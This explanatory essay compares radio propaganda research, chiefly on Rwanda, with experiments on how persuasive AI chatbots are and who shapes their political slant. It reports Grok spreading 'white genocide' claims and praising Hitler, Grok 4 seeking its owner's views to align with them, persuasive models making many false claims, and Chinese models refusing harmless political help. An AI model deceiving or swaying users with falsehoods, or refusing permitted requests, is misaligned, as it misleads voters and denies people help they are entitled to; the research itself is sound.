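In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objected that Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could receive RTLM but not who listened to it. The German study could at least check its predicted signals against subscriptions. In Zambia and Kenya, people carried radios to the fields and the market, and Rwandans without a set went to a neighbour's. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop each morning, then told people what he had heard. If such practices were common, villages with good and poor reception may have been almost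 equally exposed to the broadcasts.

As in the German study, random errors would normally hide part of an effect, so they do not explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found one, though a systematic error could. Danning suggests that the terrain influenced both the predicted signal and whether people chose to live on a hillside or in a valley, but he has no evidence that this created the link between signal and violence. He also finds it suspicious that 34% of households owned a radio when only about 20% of people could receive RTLM. A simple explanation is that people had bought radios to listen to other stations.

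Straus also cites a statistical comparison of whole communes by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. But communes with good reception were more often in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the rebels advanced early. Yanagizawa-Drott compared neighbouring villages to avoid such regional differences. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm found that killing began sooner in communes with better coverage, which counts against Straus's argument about timing.

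Danning then tested whether RTLM reception helped predict participation in villages left out of the calculation, and found that it did not. This makes a large effect less likely but is weak evidence against a modest one, because in half of all villages the signal covered 10% of the area or less, and a typical difference in reception changed participation by only about 12%. Danning worked for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, which publicised his article. He concedes that most of the earlier interview research also did not rule out some effect of radio. The evidence supports a real but limited effect, though there is considerable doubt about the figure of 51,000.

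### Radio after the genocide

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) avoided the problem of reception in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*. For a year, groups of Rwandans listened together to recordings of one of two radio soap operas. Paluck randomly assigned communities to hear either a story about prejudice and reconciliation between two fictional villages or one about health. Everyone received a drama through the same medium, so only the message differed.

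The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other Rwandans considered acceptable on matters such as marriage between groups and voicing disagreement. It also changed some of their behaviour. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had heard the health story tended to hand them to a local official, while those that had heard the reconciliation story were more likely to discuss what to do with them and manage them together.

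This is the cleanest evidence from Rwanda that the content of a broadcast matters. It also suggests how hate radio could influence people without changing their opinions, by convincing them that their neighbours approved of violence. But Paluck's listeners heard the drama in groups and discussed it afterwards, so personal contact reinforced the message. A person who hears the same programme alone may respond less.

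Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand studied ordinary broadcasts in *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019). The new RPF-led government took over Radio Rwanda and used it to promote a single national identity. Blouin and Mukand again used the hills to compare people with better and worse reception, and gave them experimental tasks. People with more exposure to government radio thought less in ethnic terms, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face. The government punished speech it considered divisive, so participants had good reason to give approved answers. One task therefore tested whether they mixed up speakers of the same ethnic group when recalling who had said what, which is hard to fake. Blouin and Mukand concluded that attitudes had really changed.

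Yanagizawa-Drott believed that Radio Rwanda's transmitters stayed in place after the genocide. If so, much the same network that had no measurable effect on violence under the old government increased trust between Hutu and Tutsi under the new one. Together with the results for RTLM, this makes it likely that political control determined the direction of radio's influence in Rwanda too, even though the country was poor, rural and at war, and had little in common with Germany in 1933 apart from a government intent on persecution.

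Much more than the programmes changed between the two governments. The RPF had won the war, many of the killers had fled or were in prison, and refugees had returned from abroad. The new government also promoted unity through schools, local meetings and the law. Comparing villages removes the average effect of these changes, but the broadcasts might have failed without them. RTLM likewise urged people to kill when the army and the militias were already doing so. One study also counts prosecutions for violence, while the other measures trust. Nobody has measured the same behaviour in the same Rwandan villages under both governments, whereas the elections of 1930 and 1933 made such a comparison possible in Germany.

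## How persuasive conversational AI is, whoever directs it

Researchers studying radio usually have to infer who heard a broadcast from subscription lists or from things that affected reception, such as hills and sunspots. With conversational AI, they can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not, much as Paluck assigned Rwandan communities to one of two radio soap operas. They then know who received the message and can compare people's opinions before and after. But most chatbot experiments measure questionnaire answers rather than votes, which the best radio studies measure.

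### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could be more persuasive than people who persuade professionally or in competition. Most of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

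In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a partner who argued for that position, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or a leading AI model, such as a version of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference in final ratings between the people who talked to that persuader and the control group, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

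| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

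An average could hide a few people who were as persuasive as the AI, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a debater, moved opinion by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

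People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is far outside its margin of error.

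The chat platform put the humans at some disadvantage. It disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A debater with prepared paragraphs might have done better if pasting had been allowed. Canvassers also lost any advantage they get from being seen and heard, and all the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. The results therefore establish that AI has an advantage in typed conversation between strangers, but not that it would have one over a trusted friend or a candidate on the doorstep.

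### Slowing the AI down

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

They first coached 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in their place. Coaching added one point to their effect, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 comes from the first experiment alone, whereas the 4.6 in the table pools three experiments.)

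The researchers then made the AI behave more like a debater. They delayed its messages by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Models do not follow word limits closely, so each day the researchers reset the limit to

new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected).

A model that had averaged 57 words over the first half of the conversations, for example, would have a target of 45 words for the rest, to bring its overall average to 51. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

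Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

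False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so accuracy helped the persuader very little.

But the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded no better. The strong correlation also rests on only thirteen averages, and the limits changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims at once. The safest conclusion is that AI's lead depends on how much it can write and how fast. That ability belongs to the medium itself, as reach did for radio, because whoever instructs the AI can use it.

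### Model size, tuning and instructions

An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested what makes some AI models more persuasive than others. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model answers) and the instructions it received.

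Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. They differed mainly in their post-training, which OpenAI had not described as an attempt to make the model more persuasive.

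The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a scoring model that predicted how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o. Many people can run a model of that size on a laptop, so persuasive AI does not require a large company's resources. The same method added only 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect.

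The most effective of eight sets of instructions was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to imitate the sympathetic listening that canvassers call "deep canvassing", did worse than the plain request. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring messages to individuals.

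The most persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent evidence produced more inaccurate claims but no extra persuasion. Combining every method had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

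The study also compared conversation with one-way messages, a difference Cantril and Allport considered basic to radio. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 conversation moved it 52% more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. That study was much smaller, so the newer result deserves more weight, but the benefit of interaction may depend on how long people talk and how the model uses its turns.

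These results suggest that AI's persuasive power depends partly on how developers train it. All the leading models can hold a fast, well-informed conversation, but developers' choices in post-training changed how persuasive those conversations were by a third or more. Raymond Williams similarly argued that radio's one-way form was partly the result of earlier decisions.

### The same models arguing for opposing candidates

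Germany in 1933 came close to an experiment in which the same equipment switched to carrying the other side's message. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment directly with AI in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that argued for one or the other of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the American experiment, about 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, usually in around six minutes.

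At first sight the AI did better for the Democrat. When the conversation was about policy, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports, the AI backing Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The AI backing Trump moved her supporters 2.3 points towards him. The answers to a more concrete question, how people would vote if the election were held that day, show no consistent advantage for either side:

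| Candidate the AI supported | Gain in stated votes (percentage points) | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harris (US, Democrat) | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Trump (US, Republican) | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Carney (Canada, Liberal) | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Poilievre (Canada, Conservative) | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland, centrist) | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Nawrocki (Poland, right-wing) | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

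Each row compares people who talked to that candidate's AI with people who talked to the opponent's, so the estimate includes any votes that the opponent's AI took away. The estimate is higher for the left or centre candidate in the United States and Poland and for the Conservative in Canada, but the margins of error overlap in all three countries. The sides may really differ, but these experiments are too small to show it.

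Most claims were accurate, but Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, that AI made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, suggested in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that the models had picked up the inaccuracies from right-leaning material on the internet. An AI tool did the fact-checking, so any slant in the tool could account for part of the gap. Despite the inaccuracies, Poilievre's AI had the largest estimated effect of the six. When Lin and colleagues told that AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell from 9.8 points to about three.

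The weaker American results are probably due more to the voters than to the models. Most people already knew Harris and Trump very well and had settled opinions about them. In a related Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, which most people had thought less about, the effects reached double digits on the 100-point scale. As with radio, people's existing beliefs limited how much a message could persuade them.

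The American experiment also found that Harris's supporters said they were slightly more likely to vote after talking to the AI that argued for her, as did Trump's supporters after talking to the one that argued for him. Talking to the opposing candidate's AI did not discourage either group from voting. Broadcasts, too, sometimes encouraged people who already agreed with them. But people tend to overestimate how reliably they will vote, so a stated likelihood of voting is an even weaker guide to behaviour than a stated choice of candidate.

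### How long the effects last

After a month, about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study of 19 models.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 participants in their three opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

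The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, and the 1.9 points could be as little as 0.4. Even so, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Its persistence also suggests that participants had not simply given in to the amount of text, since opinions people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

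For a campaign, a conversation in the last week before an election could retain most of its effect until polling day, while one in the spring would retain very little. But these figures describe a few conversations with no later reminders. Coughlin spoke to his listeners every Sunday, and many people now consult a chatbot every day. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop responding.

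### Reaching people who did not ask to talk

The participants in all these studies had signed up for paid online research. In the comparison with experts, they earned about £12 an hour, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give that much time to a stranger's argument about policy. Participants in the 2025 *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for about seven, which is some evidence that payment was not their only reason for staying. Still, they had already set time aside for a survey, unlike someone who receives an unexpected message at work.

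In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns used AI agents to text voters, answer their questions and in some cases try to change their minds. Few of the texts seem to have led to conversations. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent more than three million texts and started over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had an exchange with his agent.

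Such a low response rate limits the effect of even a very persuasive AI. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% of them reply. If half of those 1,700 people do not yet support the candidate, and the AI wins over one in ten of that half, the campaign gains 85 votes, or less than 0.1% of the people it texted. The imaginary radio station in the opening section had the same persuasion rate but reached 40% of voters, and it gained two percentage points.

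Eighty-five votes can still decide a local election, and texting is much cheaper than paying canvassers. The people who reply may also be unusually interested. Vector's Marty Santalucia said 10% to 20% of them stayed in the conversation for at least an hour. But they chose to take part, and many may already have had firm opinions, which makes them more like a political rally's audience than a broadcast's.

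Santalucia's firm also trains its agents in deep canvassing, one of the approaches that did worse than a plain instruction in the *Science* study. His agents may do it better than the models in that experiment, but the campaigns' figures measure replies and conversations, not votes, so they don't show whether this is the case.

Chatbots can reach far more people when voters start the conversation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that support the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident but no better informed. That would be what Lazarsfeld and Merton called canalisation.

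These conversations were more common than replies to campaign texts, but only a minority of people had them. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic news report on American research, 8% of adults told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. The same report describes a Yale University study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week. When they tried four chatbots before the midterms, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. The study examined what people asked and how the chatbots responded, but did not measure whether anyone voted differently.

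Most of the experiments on persuasion used an AI instructed to argue for one side. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, so the results cannot show how much everyday conversations change votes. A chatbot can also affect an election without persuading anyone. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline or a required step. Anthropic, whose Claude did badly in the test, replied that part of the research had used a programming interface where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results.

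Rival messages would probably reduce AI's effect further. In the experiments, participants heard from one advocate for up to ten turns and nobody argued the other side, so within the conversation that advocate had something like the monopoly that Lazarsfeld and Merton described. In a real campaign, both parties can use AI, and voters also hear from newspapers, friends and the candidates. Equal access would not make AI harmless, but much of its effect might cancel out, as happens with other campaign methods.

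### Why attitude points are not persuasion rates

AI's 13 points can't be compared directly with radio's persuasion rates, such as the 9.8% for Nazi broadcasts in 1933 or the 28% for Coughlin. The 13 points are an average of how far everyone's attitudes moved, while a persuasion rate counts only people who changed what they did.

Suppose 100 people each rate a candidate at 30 out of 100 and will vote for her only if their rating passes 50. If a conversation moves them all to 40, the average rises by ten points and nobody votes differently. If it moves 20 of them to 80 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average also rises by ten points, but she gains 20 votes. If all 100 had started at 45 and each had risen by ten points, she would have gained 100 votes. The same average rise can therefore mean a persuasion rate of 0%, 20% or 100%, depending on where people started and how the change was spread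 among them.

Some of the AI results look more like persuasion rates. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, went from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them. One in ten is, by coincidence, almost exactly the estimate for Nazi radio. The voters in the experiments stated an intention a few minutes after a conversation, and Rand himself warned AFP that intentions are not votes, whereas the Germans cast ballots after five weeks of broadcasts, arrests and press bans.

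The AI figures include only people who talked to the AI, whereas Adena and colleagues had to guess how many Germans had been listening to the radio. Radio's rates also combine many hours of listening, while the AI figures usually come from a single conversation. Some of these differences make AI look more persuasive than it would be in a campaign and others less persuasive, so no simple correction would put the two on the same scale.

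Myers and Rosenbluth report that a brief conversation was about four times as persuasive as a television advertisement from recent presidential elections. However, a six-minute conversation takes many times longer than a typical advertisement, and people can see an advertisement without agreeing to a discussion. The comparison is reasonable for the effect of one encounter on someone who takes part, but it does not show that a campaign would win more votes by spending its advertising budget on chatbots.

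A field experiment could produce a figure more comparable to those for radio. A campaign could offer AI conversations to voters in randomly chosen precincts, record how many people took part, and compare the official results with those in the other precincts. This would give a persuasion rate for AI in a real election. The experiment would need a great many precincts, because with a response rate of 1.7%, even a highly persuasive chatbot would barely change the vote totals.

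## Who decides what AI systems say

In the election experiments of 2024 and 2025, AI argued for Harris or Trump depending on researchers' instructions. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's political slant depends on decisions about the text a developer trains it on, its post-training, the system prompt an operator adds, the products that show people its answers, and the law. Different parties make these decisions, just as different parties controlled radio licences, transmitters and scripts. Institutions that have never dealt with the developer also have some influence.

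### State media in the training data

A language model learns from text, most of it copied from the web. A government that puts enough of its own text on the web can therefore influence models it neither owns nor regulates. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens with Chinese state media.

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which was 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to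 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less strongly. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

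The 80% measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model trained on little Chinese text may also be easier to shift than a commercial model trained on a lot of it. Waight and colleagues therefore put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose that answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

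The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, where the press was less free, models' answers tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the original study, tested newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more the local-language answers favoured the government. Countries with a free press differ from the rest in many other ways, so the correlation alone cannot show why the pattern occurs, but the Llama experiment makes training data a plausible cause.

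Small languages are probably the most exposed to state influence, because they have less independent text to dilute what a government publishes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state-media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Cleaning the training data would not remove all of this influence, since many chatbots also look up web pages while answering. The same study found that a system's answers differed more between languages when it drew on state media written for foreigners.

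Some developers filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde removed Russian state propaganda from the training text of a model for European languages. The company argued that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages give a false picture of what people think. This is reasonable, but the filter replaces the Russian state's choice of text with the company's. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has also tried to influence what a model learns from. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), he asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, and described these as politically incorrect but true.

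### Post-training and a new version of Grok

In post-training, developers reward some answers over others, which can strengthen or counteract what a model learned from its training text. Outsiders see only the answers the finished model gives. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion, varying the user's stated politics. The two versions took significantly different positions on abortion, and the newer one was more likely to give conservatives an answer.

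The change was in line with Musk's public statements, but the audit could not establish whether xAI had intended it or separate the effect of post-training from that of new data or instructions. Nobody can run further tests on the old version because xAI has withdrawn it.

xAI uses Grok's politics as a selling point. In early 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News, for *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk posted screenshots of chatbots answering whether America is on stolen land, in which Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude yes, and Gemini that the matter was complex. A few examples chosen by the owner are poor evidence of how Grok usually answers, but they do show what he wanted customers to notice. OpenAI replied that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. That figure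 comes from the company's own tests and depends on what it counts as bias.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

A system prompt is much quicker to change than a model's training. It is ordinary text that the model receives with every conversation, so an employee can rewrite it in minutes and affect every user at once. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users normally cannot see such changes and may mistake their effects for fixed traits of the model.

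xAI had trouble with these instructions three times in six months. In February 2025, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts, Grok briefly excluded sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not say who had made the change. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review,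 and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the 4 July weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI had added public instructions for Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In its apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company instead blamed outdated instructions that an update had mistakenly restored on the night of 7 July. These were live for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

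The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of these lines was missing from the prompts xAI had published. Outsiders must therefore rely on xAI's own account of which instructions caused the outburst, although the company had promised in May to let the public review every change.

That same month, Grok 4 showed another slant, this time without being instructed to. When users asked for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the official prompt did not mention his opinions and asked for sources representing all sides. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI explained that the model could identify xAI as its maker and searched for the company's views to align with them. xAI then added an instruction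 not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

These episodes show that someone with access can change what a widely used chatbot says quickly but imprecisely. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Patrick Hall says that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. A radio announcer given a script could be expected to read it, whereas xAI's instructions had effects that the company said it had not wanted, and it had to switch the chatbot off.

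### What a slanted chatbot does to its users

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted answers affect users in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned about 300 American Democrats and Republicans to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants used it to help them form opinions on little-known political topics and, in another task, to divide a city's budget as if they were its mayor.

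In both tasks, people who had used a slanted chatbot moved towards its side, including people from the other party. Those who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but that link was weak.

This is closer to everyday use than the experiments in which AI openly argued for a candidate, because participants were asking for help and nobody had told them about the slant. But the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm views, and the budget was imaginary, so participants' decisions about it had no real consequences. The results are good evidence that a hidden slant can influence a decision made minutes later, but they provide little evidence about votes for candidates whom people already know.

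### From the chatbot to the feed and the encyclopedia

A model's slant matters more when its owner also controls other places where people read. xAI owns X, where users can call Grok into any public discussion. The audit of X's code lists a statement by Musk that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the algorithm that selects posts for users' feeds. If this happens, one company's model could influence both which political arguments people see and the answers they get when they ask whether those arguments are true. The statement describes a plan, though, and does not show that the feed favours one side.

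xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, which opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so people who never visit it may still read its claims in another company's chatbot. Since around April it has not reviewed the edits that users suggest.

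In the study's example of the encyclopedia's slant, Wikipedia says neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text gave a probability of almost 100% that whoever wrote Grokipedia's sentence supported conservatives, and almost zero for Wikipedia's. Those figures measure the program's confidence rather than the strength of the slant, which is mild in this sentence. The number of citations also does not measure how many people read them.

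### Content rules in China and purchasing rules in the United States

Governments can also tell developers what their models may say. China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also forbid content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment.

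In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' refusals follow the same political logic. They asked ten models for help with political activities, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

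General caution does not explain this pattern, since a cautious model should treat the same march the same way in any country. The pattern resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. But the models also refused some requests that involved only criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a harmless one.

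Chinese models also differ from American ones in their data and design, so the experiment does not prove that the 2023 rules caused the refusals. In Messing's comparison of nine recent models, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. State media in the training data mainly affected answers in Chinese in the Llama experiment, so V4 Pro's strong slant in English suggests that the developer's choices mattered too. However, DeepSeek may simply have used more Chinese text.

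The United States has no comparable rules for chatbots offered to the public, but its government is a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that made models inaccurate. Sellers could disclose their system prompts or test results to help show that they complied. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

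A company can sell the government one model and the public another, but maintaining two costs money, so the order may also affect the models everyone else uses. Because the order is vague, a seller cannot predict what an official will call partisan and has a reason to avoid anything that might offend. American station owners with six-month licences were in a similar position. The effect could resemble that of the penalties in China, on a much smaller scale. People outside the companies cannot easily tell whether the order has changed any answers, because developers often revise their models for other reasons.

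The government has also used its purchasing power against a developer. In early 2026, Fox News reported that Trump said he would order a federal ban on Anthropic's AI after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. The dispute was about military uses of AI, so it was not an application of the order on political slant. But it gave other sellers a reason to take the government's wishes seriously.

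### Measuring the power of an AI company

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, far more people than any radio network of the 1930s could reach. But most of them don't ask it about politics, and those who do also get news elsewhere. In *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat (2018) proposed a measure that takes this into account. He defined a media owner's power as its ability to make voters choose a candidate they would have rejected if all reporting had been unbiased.

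The measure is based on attention. A voter who follows four news sources equally gives each a quarter of her attention, and an owner's share is the total for all the sources it controls. Prat then made pessimistic assumptions to find an upper limit on the owner's power. In the simplest case, the owner always favours its own candidate, all other sources report honestly, and voters believe every report without changing where they get their news.

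Suppose the owner has a share *a* of every voter's attention, and a share *q* of honest news favours the other candidate. Voters then see news for that candidate (1 − *a*) × *q* of the time. If this is less than half, the owner's candidate wins, so the owner can overcome honest news up to

*q* = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − *a*)).

Rescaled to run from 0, when the owner can only break a tie, to 1, when it can overcome any evidence, this gives

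power = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

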